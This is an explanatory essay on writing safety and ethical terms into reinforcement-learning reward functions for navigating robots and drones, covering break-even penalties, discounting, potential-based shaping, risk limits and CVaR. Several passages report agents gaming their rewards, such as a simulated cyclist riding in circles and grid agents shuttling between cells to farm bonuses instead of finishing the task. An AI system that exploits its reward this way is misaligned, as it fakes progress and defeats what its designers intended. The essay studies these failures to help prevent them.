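# Writing safety and ethics into the reward function of navigating agents: shorter routes against lower risk

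## How a reward function chooses between a short route and a safe one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Engineers use it to train machines that navigate on their own, such as rovers, drones, spacecraft, ships and road vehicles. What the machine learns depends on the reward function, the formula that assigns a number to each moment of its behaviour. A formula that counts only distance or time trains the machine to take risks for a shorter path, because danger reduces the reward only by making the machine less likely to arrive. Engineers and philosophers have proposed several ways to make navigating machines prefer safety, but they disagree about how much to give up for extra safety and when the result should be called "ethical".

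### States, actions and returns

The learning program is called the agent. At each step, the agent observes a state (its position and battery charge, say) and takes an action, such as one move north. The world then moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be negative. If those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. The return is the total reward collected over a run, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Saying that an agent "prefers" a route means only that the route has the higher expected return.

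An agent usually starts without knowing which actions lead where, so it has to explore by trying actions whose outcomes it cannot predict. Exploration can wreck a machine before it has learned anything. Later rewards also count for less than immediate ones, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the usual symbol for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1.

Reward shaping means adding reward terms to those that define the task, to guide what the agent learns. One form, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The extra terms can favour shorter paths or safer ones. The robot in *Path-conditioned Reinforcement Learning-based Local Planning for Long-Range Navigation* (2026) observes a planned path and earns a bonus when it jumps ahead along that path in a single simulation step, which happens when it has found a way past a needless detour.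 The reward also penalises collisions and tilting too far. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm reaches for a goal among pillars. It receives a constant penalty per step, so long detours reduce its total reward, and a penalty of 0.2 for every step inside a pillar. The simulated arm can pass through the pillars. In preliminary runs, where a collision ended the attempt, the policy without the extra safety term ended up colliding every time.

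### Two routes and a break-even penalty

Take a robot that has to reach a goal, and give it two routes. The short one takes 6 steps and carries a 5% chance of losing the robot. The long one takes 12 steps and carries a 0.5% chance. Each step costs 1. A loss costs L, which includes the forgone goal: if arriving is worth 50 and the machine 100, L is 150. To keep the sums simple, suppose that the robot pays for every step of its route even when it never arrives, and leave discounting aside for the moment. The expected costs are

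- short route: 6 + 0.05L
- long route: 12 + 0.005L

The long route has the higher reward when 0.045L exceeds 6, which means L must exceed about 133. At this value, called the break-even penalty, the two routes have equal rewards. With L at 100, the short route has a reward of −11 and the long one −12.5, so the robot takes the short one. With L at 200, the rewards are −16 and −13, so it takes the long one.

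The choice of route depends on the ratio of the penalty L to the step cost, so doubling both changes nothing. The probabilities matter as much as the penalty. If the true risk on the short route is 2% rather than 5%, the break-even penalty rises to 400; if it is 10%, the penalty falls to about 63. Choosing L carefully therefore achieves little if the 5% is a guess.

A large penalty can also be weaker than it looks. In *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the robot receives at most 50 for tracking its person and loses 200 when an obstacle comes closer than a safety threshold. A manoeuvre that gains the full 50 therefore raises the expected return if it adds less than a one-in-four chance of the penalty, even though the paper presents the penalty as an "absolute safety override".

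The same form is also used outside robotics. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose examples include surgery and school discipline, scores a decision as its expected outcome minus the rate of harm multiplied by a weight β, which has the same role as L. It measures harm against a reference action.

### What discounting does to distant harm

At a discount factor of 0.99, a harm 100 steps away is weighted by 0.99^100, or about 37%. Suppose that the 5% and the 0.5% are chances of a fuel leak, and that the leak does its damage 100 steps after the start. If the step costs are discounted at the same rate, the break-even penalty rises from 133 to about 334. An agent with L at 200, which would take the long route without discounting, now takes the short one, although the designer considers the leak just as bad as before.

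This discounting makes sense if, as *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) supposes, the run has a 1 − γ chance of ending after every step for reasons unrelated to the task. The discounted safety value is then exactly the probability that nothing goes wrong before the run ends. The late leak counts for 37% because there is a 63% chance that the run is over by then. This may suit a machine whose operators could switch it off at any moment, but it suits a leak badly because the fuel keeps spreading after the run has stopped.

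Discounting favours short routes even when steps carry no penalty. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for the case where each action has only one possible outcome. A safe arrival after N steps has the value β^N, where β is the discount factor, so among policies that arrive safely, the one that takes the fewest steps has the highest value.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, show the trade-off between return and risk on a grid of 36 squares. Eleven squares along two edges are error states, which end the run. One goal is right beside them and another is in the far corner. The agent earns 1 for reaching either goal and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.9, and each move misses its intended direction with a probability of 21%. From some squares, the lowest-risk policy heads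 for the distant goal, while the highest-return policy does not, because discounting reduces the reward for a longer route. The highest-return policy has two more squares from which the chance of ending in an error state is above 13%. Its average value is 0.46, about 4% higher than the lowest-risk policy's 0.442.

How large must a penalty be to outweigh discounting altogether? Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive an answer for a world without chance. Their example is a car that has not yet touched a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop. Call such a state irrecoverable, and let H be the largest number of steps between entering one and the harm itself. An agent that enters it can collect at most the highest reward, r_max, for H steps, and then pays a penalty C at every step for ever. An agent that stays safe collects at least the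 lowest reward, r_min, for ever. Staying safe is always the better choice if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

With rewards between −1 and 0 and γ at 0.99, C has to exceed about 1.1 if the harm follows within 10 steps, and about 2.7 if it can take 100. The guarantee requires a choice with no danger. Both of the robot's routes carry some risk, so no value of L can eliminate the chance of loss. A very large L only makes the robot choose the route with the smaller chance.

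### What the loss stands for, and when avoiding it is ethical

The arithmetic is the same whether L stands for the price of the machine, an injury to a bystander, the failure of the mission (undelivered medicine, lost rock samples) or damage to the environment. Risk in the usual engineering sense is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. A route can carry a low risk of one harm and a high risk of another. For example, a corridor full of people may be the safest place for the robot but put bystanders at risk. A carefully designed reward function therefore needs a separate probability and penalty for each harm.

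Some designers set different penalties for hitting different things. *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) varies both the collision penalty and the distance at which the robot starts losing reward for being too close, depending on the type of thing it might hit. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), a robot earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.5 for hitting a person and 0.05 for hitting an obstacle. Hitting a person thus counts ten times as much as hitting an obstacle and half as much as reaching the goal. These numbers are chosen to make training work, and probably nobody would defend them as a valuation of an injured person. Geibel and Wysotzki doubt that such a valuation belongs in the return at all. They give the example of a chemical plant whose return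 is its yield. It seems wrong to them to treat an explosion as just another deduction from that return when human lives are at stake. They define risk as simply the probability of entering an error state, and keep it separate from the return.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, argue that an agent's preference for safety counts as moral only if a distinct reward function represents moral good and bad. They draw on metanormative theory, the part of philosophy that studies what morality has in common with other standards of conduct, such as prudence, which concerns an individual's own interests. The ordinary reward function, read as the agent's own goal, gives a standard of prudence. A robot that goes round a fire because its own destruction would lower its return is prudent in this sense. In a well-known experiment by Noothigattu and colleagues,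 a Pac-Man player learned not to eat ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the learned reward mixed game points with the intended moral penalties, which left no principled basis for calling any of the behaviour moral.

The test gives a slightly odd result for the two routes. An agent behaves the same way whether an L of 200 is all hardware damage or mostly a bystander's broken leg, so someone who sees only the total cannot tell prudence from ethics. That objection seems right as far as it goes. A designer can meet much of it by writing the bystander's share as a separate term and adding it only at the end, though the policy that maximises the sum may still not be the most moral one available. The line between prudence and ethics also depends on the circumstances. For example, losing a drone is only a matter of money unless someone is waiting for what it carries. "Ethical term" is a convenient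 name for any part of the reward or cost that represents harm, risk or duty rather than progress on the task, whether or not it would pass this test.

### From the Burning Room to a field of research

*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) includes a choice of routes as one of its two test problems. In this problem, called the Burning Room, a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The short route leads through the flames and may destroy the robot. The long route avoids them but leaves a 5% chance that the object burns first. Fetching the object gives a reward of 10 by the short route and 6 by the long one. Losing the robot subtracts 20 if the person values the robot more than the object, and 5 if not. The robot isn't told which is true but can ask, which subtracts 0.5.

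If there is a fire, the paper scores the long way at 5.7 and the short way at −11 or 6.5, depending on what the person values, and concludes that the robot should ask first. On those figures, asking is the best choice only when the robot is between about 63% and 97% sure that the person puts the object first. A robot that thinks both answers equally likely can expect at most 5.6 from asking (the average of 5.7 and 6.5, minus the 0.5 deducted for asking), so it does better to take the long way without asking, which scores 5.7.

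*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) assumes that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever goal people are pursuing. It combines a policy drawn from that behaviour with the agent's own, so that engineers can concentrate on the task. *Reinforcement Learning under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) points out that a robot vacuum cleaner can clean a room in many unacceptable ways, for example while breaking a vase or harming a cat.

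Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, searched seven databases for papers published before 4 January 2024 that combined reinforcement learning with machine ethics, the study of how machines can behave ethically. They found 605 candidates and kept either 62 or 48 (the review gives both numbers). The number of papers had risen steadily since 2020, with a peak in 2023. Researchers most often changed the reward function, with 22 papers listed under that heading and 8 under the policy. Many of them treated ethics as another objective alongside the task, while others treated it as a constraint on the task. Most did not state which ethical theory they followed.

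The review found that many test problems were grids with forbidden squares, and the reviewers often found it hard to see what made these problems ethical rather than ordinary safety engineering. The same objection applies to the two-route robot as long as L is only the price of the robot. The review also found that research teams rarely shared a test problem, so they mostly compared their agents with agents that had no ethical term. Such comparisons show that an ethical term has an effect, but not which kind works best. *MoralityGym* (2026), published after the review, is a benchmark for agents that must respect a hierarchy of moral demands.

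In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) criticize the methods themselves. They argue that fixed rules fail in ambiguous or changing conditions, and that a single reward combines many moral considerations into one number, which hides the trade-offs and encourages the agent to game the reward. They would rather train agents to have dispositions that persist when the incentives change, although their proposed design still begins with a hard filter for safety.

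### Five positions

There are five main proposals for how an agent should choose a route, and designers often combine them. The simplest is to include a penalty for harm in the reward, as L does, and let the agent trade it against distance. The second is to set a limit on risk and have the agent find the best route within it, which makes the task a constrained Markov decision process. The third ranks safety first, so that distance counts only between routes that are equally safe, or nearly so. Its supporters distrust any rate for trading harm against distance. The fourth is to learn the priorities from what people do and prefer, because its supporters doubt that a designer can write them down correctly. The fifth keeps moral rules out of the reward and lets a separate component stop forbidden actions. *WayFinder* (2026) uses a similar design, in which a distance sensor halts the vehicle before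 it can hit anything and the reward counts only the efficiency of the path and the time taken.

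## Pricing harm inside the reward

The best argument for including a penalty for harm in the reward is that every choice of route already implies one. The robot with two routes acts as though the penalty for its loss were below the break-even value of about 133 if it takes the short one, and above that value if it takes the long one. A designer who writes L = 200 makes the trade-off explicit, so other people can read it, dispute it and propose a different number.

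The method also works with any learning algorithm, because the algorithm receives the reward as a single number and treats it the same way whatever that number represents. The experiments below use two very different algorithms. Q-learning estimates the return from each action in each state, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts a neural network in small steps. Neither has to change to accept a new penalty. Some of the research that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed changes the algorithm itself, for example how the agent estimates the value of a state.

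However, extra reward does not always change what the agent does. Potential-based shaping never changes the best route, so a designer who wants a safer route has to write the ethical term in another form.

### Extra reward that leaves the best route alone

A potential function, written Φ, assigns a number to every state as a rough measure of how good it is to be there. Minus the distance to the goal is a common choice. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied an extra reward of the form

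F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state the agent leaves and s′ is the state it enters. They proved that adding F to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever numbers Φ contains. They also proved a converse: if a designer can assume nothing about how the world responds to actions or about the task's own reward, no other form of extra reward carries the same guarantee.

The proof is short. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

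[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Every later term except the last cancels in the same way, and the sum telescopes to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run started.

Both of the robot's routes start from the same place, so shaping adds the same amount to each. With L at 100 and discounting again left aside, the short route has a total reward of −11 and the long one −12.5. If Φ is minus the number of steps in the shortest path to the goal, it is −6 at the start, and shaping adds 6 to each total. The totals become −5 and −6.5, so the robot still takes the short route.

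Shaping of this kind can still change how fast the agent learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a result that Wiewiora proved in 2003 for simple Q-learning. An agent that receives F and starts with all its estimates at zero updates them by the same amounts as an agent that receives no extra reward but starts with its estimates at Φ. The potential therefore acts as an initial estimate that the agent corrects through experience.

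### A penalty that changes the route changes the goal

If four cells of the short route lie beside the hazard and the designer adds a penalty of 1 for stepping onto each, the short route's total penalty rises from 11 to about 15, with L still at 100. The long route's total stays at 12.5, so the robot switches to it.

Writing the same concern as a potential of −1 on those four cells does not deter the robot from crossing them. The robot loses 1 unit of reward when it enters the first cell, gains and loses nothing while it moves along the four, and gets the 1 back when it leaves the last. With discounting, it also receives small rewards for moving between the cells, but the discounted sum of these gains and losses is still exactly zero.

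Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tried a potential of this kind. Their agent could see only a 7 × 7 window of cells and had to cross a 9 × 9 grid through the only opening in a line of lava. A step into the lava ended the run with no reward. Lowering the potential on the cells next to the lava made no measurable difference to how fast the agent learned. Early in training, 56% of runs ended in the lava, compared with 53% for the same potential without the lava term. Because the opening was in the line of lava, the term also lowered the potential around the opening, which every successful route had to use.

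An ethical term that is meant to change the route also changes the goal, so it is not shaping in the strict sense. That change is intended, but the designer cannot use the theorem to defend the term and has to argue that the new goal is better than the old one. A sensible approach is to put the harm into the task reward first, and then add a potential that helps the agent find the safer route sooner.

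### What happens when a run ends

The guarantee holds only if the potential is zero in every state that ends a run, as Grześ showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Müller and Kudenko explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that shaping removes each state's potential in the next step, but a final state has no next step, so any potential it has stays in the return. This condition matters most for agents that can be destroyed.

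Suppose the designer gives the wrecked robot a potential of −1,000, intending it as a hint. No later reward cancels the −1,000, so it lowers the expected reward of the short route by 50 and that of the long route by 5, just as raising L by 1,000 would. The robot changes its route only because the designer has unknowingly broken the condition and added a penalty to the goal.

If the potential is negative everywhere else, obeying the condition means that a step into lava raises the potential to zero and earns the agent a positive extra reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that, with a potential based on straight-line distance, an agent halfway to the goal earns about 0.5 for stepping into lava and about 0.12 for the best step forward. Dying is still never the best policy, because the extra rewards have the same discounted total whether a run ends in the lava or at the goal, and only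 reaching the goal also earns the task reward.

Early in training, though, an agent reacts to the rewards for single steps, and shaping increased the deaths. During the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps, lava ended 53% of runs with the straight-line potential, 29% with a potential that measured the path around the lava, and 22.5% without shaping. The agent with the path potential learned the task faster than the unshaped one. With a narrower view of 5 × 5 cells, lava ended 58% of runs with the straight-line potential, 43% with the path potential and 19% without shaping. The theorem covers only which policy is best, so it does not limit how many machines are lost while the agent learns.

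### Recent extensions of the guarantee

Researchers have since shown that the potential may change during training, provided that each step uses the potential in force when the agent leaves one state and the one in force when it arrives at the next. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, supplies a potential that the system keeps improving throughout training. A bad potential can slow the agent's learning but cannot change which policy is best. Bahrpeyma warns that this guarantee can fail when a system stores past steps and learns from them again later. If the system recalculates only one half of a stored shaping reward with a newer potential, the terms no longer cancel.

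Müller and Kudenko studied the effect of adding the same constant to the potential of every state that does not end a run. In theory this does not change the best policy, but it changes how soon the agent finds it, because the agent compares the rewards it receives with its initial estimates. On a 25 × 25 grid, they used the ideal potential, which is the true value of each state. An agent whose initial estimates were 0 quickly settled on a good route, while agents that started from 1 or −1 had still not done so after 100,000 training steps. The right constant can make up for bad initial estimates. But because the potential of final states has to stay at zero, adding a constant can also make all of them, including the goal, look either attractive or repellent to an agent in training.

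Another extension concerns exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where ordinary rewards are very rare, such bonuses have led agents to seek out danger, a habit researchers call "dancing with skulls". Earlier methods made the bonus harmless by subtracting it later in the run or fading it out during training. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that agents trained with these methods did no better in the game than agents with the plain bonus.

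Their own method, ADOPS, uses the agent's separate estimates of the task return and the bonus return. It adjusts the bonus only where it would make an inferior action look better than the best one, or make one of several equally good actions look worse than the others. The total bonus can then depend on what the agent does, which the potential form rules out, without changing which policies are best. The proof holds exactly for true values, but a working agent has only estimates. Agents trained with ADOPS still outperformed those trained with the plain bonus.

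All of these methods preserve the original goal, so if that goal gives no weight to a bystander, the best policy under the shaped reward won't either.

### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

Extra rewards that are not potential-based can create loopholes. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and the agent learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly. Ng and colleagues traced such failures to the lack of a potential-based form.

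Khabibullaev and Dandekar reproduced the fault on purpose. They gave the agent a bonus for every step that brought it closer to the goal and no penalty for steps away from it. Going back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and earns up to 0.118 each time. If the agent never stops, the discounted total can reach 0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2, while the task's own reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. None of 20 training runs produced an agent that could do the task. On the lava map, these agents also died less often than any others early in training, in 7.7% of runs, presumably because an agent that shuttles between two safe cells seldom meets lava. Judging the rewards by deaths alone would therefore have favoured this one, despite its failure at the task.

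Language models make the same mistake when they write reward functions. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for a set of small tasks, including one in which the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One function gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. On a map with lava, the agent succeeded 38% of the time with rewards that the model wrote in a single attempt, compared with 64% with no extra reward.

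Supporters of pricing can reply that these are faults in particular formulas. A bonus the agent can earn only once, such as one for picking up the key, cannot accumulate, although Wang and colleagues note that it can still change which route the agent prefers. A designer who only wants to guide the agent towards the goal can use potential-based shaping, where the agent gains almost nothing by going round a loop.

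Designers can also look for the fault, since a high reward with a low success rate is a warning sign. Wang and colleagues gave the language model such warnings and a list of common mistakes, then let it revise its work. The average success rate on the key-and-door task rose from 58% to 98%. The list alone accounted for much of the gain, and the warnings were sometimes wrong. In a test on a different task, with only three runs for each version, agents succeeded 100% of the time with the warning switched off and 71% with it on.

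Rewards for doing good are fully exposed to this loophole, but penalties for harm are less so, because an agent that goes round again is penalized again.

### Numbers set by hand and numbers from a model

The most common objection to pricing harm is that the penalties are arbitrary. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, ask why a one-minute delay to a medical drone should carry a penalty of 10 rather than 50, and note that collision penalties in published driving rewards range from 10 to 1,000. They propose taking the values from mathematical models that specialists already use for the same kind of decision, an approach they call modelled ethics.

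The tests used simulated drones, all trained by Q-learning, flying over grids of 20 × 20 cells. Each of the three ethical settings had five grids with random start and end points. The 90 experiments compared five hand-set reward functions with one modelled reward on each grid. One programmer set the values by hand and adjusted them after each attempt, as engineers usually do. Five attempts is one more than the average recorded in earlier research.

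In the disaster setting, a drone chooses a path for dropping emergency aid, and each grid has five hotspots with larger populations and economies than their surroundings. The model uses three formulas to predict deaths, people affected and damage costs from an area's size, population and economic output. The researchers multiplied the three predictions to measure how much an area needed aid. For the hand-set rewards, the programmer tried 10, 50 and 100 for entering a hotspot and 0, 50 and 100 for reaching the end, with −1 for any other step. The best combination was 10 for a hotspot and 100 for the end. With the modelled reward, the drone relieved more predicted damage in total than with the average hand-set reward on four of the five grids, and more per cell on three. The best hand-set reward beat the modelled reward on some grids.

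In the wildlife setting, a drone crosses a game reserve and should disturb the animals as little as possible. The researchers took the animals' reactions from published data on how land mammals respond to drones. They modelled the ecosystem with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which describe how the numbers of predators and prey affect each other. The reward for entering a cell is minus the difference between the ecosystem without the drone and with it. The programmer's best attempt at setting rewards by hand used a penalty of 50 for scaring animals away and a reward of 10 at the end. Drones with the modelled reward caused no disturbance on any of the five grids, while those with hand-set rewards often did despite the penalty, and the difference was statistically significant.

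In the healthcare setting, a drone takes a defibrillator to a person in cardiac arrest. The modelled reward comes from a curve that relates the chance of survival to the delay before treatment. This reward did better than the average hand-set reward but only matched the best one, which subtracted 1 for every step. When speed is the only ethical aim, the shortest path is best, and a simple reward is enough to find it.

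The averages make the modelled rewards look better than they should, because they include a designer's early failures, whereas a designer who has made five attempts will use the best one. The researchers also scored the drones on predicted damage, changes to the ecosystem and expected survival, which are the same quantities that the modelled rewards contain. The test therefore measured how well the hand-set numbers reproduced the models, and it cannot show that the models are morally right. The conclusion that hand-set rewards give inconsistent results is better supported. Their results varied a good deal with the values the programmer chose and with the grid, so a designer who makes only one attempt risks a poor result.

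Rigley and colleagues argue that even if moral principles are the same in every field, as some philosophers would insist, carrying out our duties takes knowledge of the particular case. The wildlife results support them. The model and the programmer marked different cells as harmful, so better tuning of the programmer's penalty would not have been enough.

### Why the researchers moved the rewards below zero

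In the disaster and healthcare settings, Rigley and colleagues subtracted the highest value on the grid from the value of every cell to stop the drone from circling valuable cells. The best cell then has a value of 0, and every other cell has a negative value.

Under their best hand-set disaster reward, a drone could earn more by circling than by finishing. The reward is 10 for a hotspot, −1 for an ordinary cell and 100 for finishing, with a discount factor of 0.96. Suppose the drone earns the 10 on every visit and the run has no time limit. When it is next to both a hotspot and its destination, it can finish at once and collect 100, or it can shuttle forever between the hotspot and an ordinary cell for a discounted total of (10 − 0.96) / (1 − 0.96²), or about 115. If no cell except the destination gives a positive reward, another lap cannot raise the return, and the drone does better to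 finish.

But Müller and Kudenko point out that adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy in a task that ends. A longer run collects the constant more often, so subtracting one favours shorter routes. With L at 200, the two-route robot prefers the long route, which costs 13, to the short one, which costs 16. Subtracting 1 more from the reward for every step raises those costs to 25 and 22, so the robot now takes the short route, and the break-even penalty doubles to about 267. A designer who makes this subtraction to prevent circling would have to raise the penalty along with the step cost to keep the robot on the safer route.

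### The values that a model leaves open

Each modelled reward also includes 50 for reaching the end, a number the researchers chose themselves. They acknowledge that someone has to set this number and that choosing the model also takes care.

The number determines how much harm a drone will do in order to finish. In the wildlife setting, a drone can fly back and forth over undisturbed cells without penalty, so, leaving discounting aside, it gains by completing its journey only if the disturbance on the way totals less than 50 on the model's scale. The designer can't determine from the predator-prey equations whether that is the right amount, because they describe only the animals, not how important the flight is.

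In the disaster setting, the reward of 50 for finishing may hardly matter. The constant terms of the three formulas are about 976, 205,645 and 17,968, and their product is about 3.6 trillion. Unless the program rescales the result, even small differences between cells will outweigh the 50. The researchers also made a moral choice in how they combined the formulas, treating deaths, people affected and damage costs as equally important. The predicted costs rise with an area's economic output, so on that measure a richer area counts as needing more help.

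A supporter of modelled rewards can answer that a few explicit choices are easier to defend than dozens of hidden ones. How exact those choices must be depends on the available routes. The two-route robot makes the same decision for every L above 133, so a designer who values the loss at 200 and a critic who values it at 2,000 would send it the same way. They would pick different routes only if the break-even penalty lay between their two figures.

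## Setting a limit on risk and optimising within it

Supporters of limits propose to fix the tolerable risk and let the agent find the shortest route that respects it. A designer may not know whether losing the robot is as bad as 200 extra steps or 2,000, but may still be able to say that losing it on one trip in a hundred is tolerable and on one trip in twenty is not. Some engineers already work from such figures. *Belief-Conditioned One-Step Diffusion* (2025), which plans routes for an autonomous survey vessel, sets a target of no more than 2% risk violations.

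A limit also keeps harm separate from the return, so the designer doesn't have to deduct an explosion from a chemical plant's yield, which Geibel and Wysotzki objected to. The limit also means the same thing when the designer changes the rest of the reward. If the designer doubles the step cost to stop the robot from circling but leaves the penalty at 200, the robot goes back to the short route. A 1% limit would still allow at most a 1% risk after the same change.

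### Separate totals for reward and cost

The standard model for this approach is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a second number to each step, the cost, and a limit on how much cost the agent may run up. The reward measures progress on the task and the cost measures harm. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, and D(π) is its expected total cost, the agent's problem is to

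maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η

where η is the limit. If losing the robot has a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost, D(π) is the probability of loss, and η = 0.01 is a 1% limit.

Designers often discount the cost in the same way as the reward, which loosens the limit on distant harm. At a discount factor of 0.99, a 1% limit on the discounted total allows about a 2.7% chance of a loss 100 steps away. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by limiting the undiscounted cost of the whole run.

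### How an algorithm finds the price

Most learning algorithms can only maximise a single number, so the usual method turns the limit back into a price. It introduces a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, and combines reward and cost as

J(π) − λ(D(π) − η)

The algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise this expression and adjusts λ, which cannot be negative, to minimise it. If the cost is above the limit, raising λ lowers the expression without bound, so the best policy must keep the cost within the limit. If the cost is below the limit, the expression is smallest when λ is 0, and the agent is not penalised for risks that the limit allows.

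In practice the two adjustments alternate. The algorithm trains the policy for a while on the reward minus λ times the cost, measures the cost, and then updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + κ(D − η))

where κ sets the size of the update. Take the two-route robot with a limit of 1%, a reward of −1 per step and κ at 500. With λ at 0 the robot takes the short route. Its 5% risk is 4 percentage points over the limit, so λ rises by 20 in each round. After seven rounds λ reaches 140, which is above the break-even penalty of 133, and the robot switches to the long route. That route is half a percentage point under the limit, so λ now falls by 2.5 per round. When it reaches 132.5, the robot takes the short route once, λ jumps to 152.5, and eight rounds on the long route follow. The cycle then repeats, with one round in nine on the short route.

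Taking the short route one time in nine is also the best possible mixture. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, its risk is 0.05p + 0.005(1 − p), which equals 0.01 when p is 1/9. The average length is then 11.3 steps, compared with 12 for a robot that always takes the long route. But a designer who stops the algorithm gets only the route the robot chose in the last round. One time in nine, the resulting policy always takes the short route, which has five times the permitted risk.

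The calculations above also assume that the algorithm knows the risk exactly. If it estimates a 1% risk from batches of 100 runs, more than a third of the batches will contain no loss, and the algorithm will lower the penalty for risk after each of those.

### One trip in nine

Setting a limit on risk still implies a trade-off between harm and route length. Under the 1% limit, the best policy mixes the two routes. Mixing makes sense only if the routes are equally good, so the robot acts as though losing it were as bad as taking 133 extra steps. Nobody chose that number; it follows from the routes, where each extra percentage point of permitted risk saves 1.33 steps, and it is the same for any limit between 0.5% and 5%. If the long route took 60 steps, the number under the same 1% limit would be 1,200.

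Supporters of pricing can object that such differences are wasteful. Suppose the robot makes half its trips where the long route takes 12 steps and half where it takes 60. With a 1% limit at each site, the average trip takes 32.7 steps. If the robot instead always takes the long route at the first site, and takes the short one on two trips in nine at the second, the average falls to 30 steps and the overall risk is still 1%. However, the risk is now 0.5% at the first site and 1.5% at the second. That hardly matters if the only loss is hardware, but it matters a good deal if the danger is to people who live near the routes, since the limit was meant to give them all the same protection.

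A limit on average risk also permits some high-risk trips. Out of 900 trips, 100 take the short route, with about 5 robots lost, and 800 take the long route, with about 4 lost. These nine losses are exactly the permitted 1%. If the robots carry medicine, one patient in nine depends on a trip with a 5% chance of failure, to save an average of two-thirds of a step per trip. A designer who finds this unacceptable can require every trip to meet the limit, which leaves only the long route.

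If the limit is below 0.5%, neither route meets it, so the multiplier keeps rising and the algorithm never converges. The designer then has to relax the limit or cancel the trip, whereas a penalty would always produce a choice of route.

### Limits on the worst outcomes

Averages can also hide the size of a harm. Suppose one policy does 2 units of damage on every trip, while another does 100 units on 2 trips in every 100 and none on the rest. Both average 2. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Over the worst 5 trips in 100, it is 2 for the steady policy and 40 for the erratic one, so a CVaR limit of 10 rules out only the erratic policy. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the limit to the CVaR of the total cost instead of its expected value and leaves the rest of the constrained problem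 unchanged. If the chosen share is all outcomes, this becomes the ordinary limit on expected cost.

CVaR does not stop the robot from taking the dangerous route one time in nine. If the only possible harm is losing the robot, every loss is equally bad, so the average harm over the worst 5% of trips is the probability of loss divided by 0.05, as long as that probability is at most 5%. Limiting this CVaR to 0.2 is therefore the same as limiting the probability of loss to 1%, and the same mixture of routes satisfies both limits. CVaR makes a difference when some harms are much worse than others.

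The agent becomes more cautious as CVaR averages over a smaller share of the worst outcomes. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) minimises CVaR directly to plan routes for a planetary rover when some stretches may turn out to be costly. The policy that minimises the average cost sometimes leads to a very costly trip, while the one that minimises the average of the worst 10% avoids every uncertain stretch. On the survey vessel, narrowing the share from the worst 10% to 5% and then 1% cut risk violations from 1.61% to 0.57% and then 0.43%, but the vessel used more energy because it switched its sensors on sooner.

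Caution can also stop an agent from reaching its goal. In *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026), one planner's average number of dangerous encounters fell from 2.16 to 0.61 in one test, and it still reached the goal every time. In another test, encounters fell from 2.83 to 1.78, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 68% to 27%.

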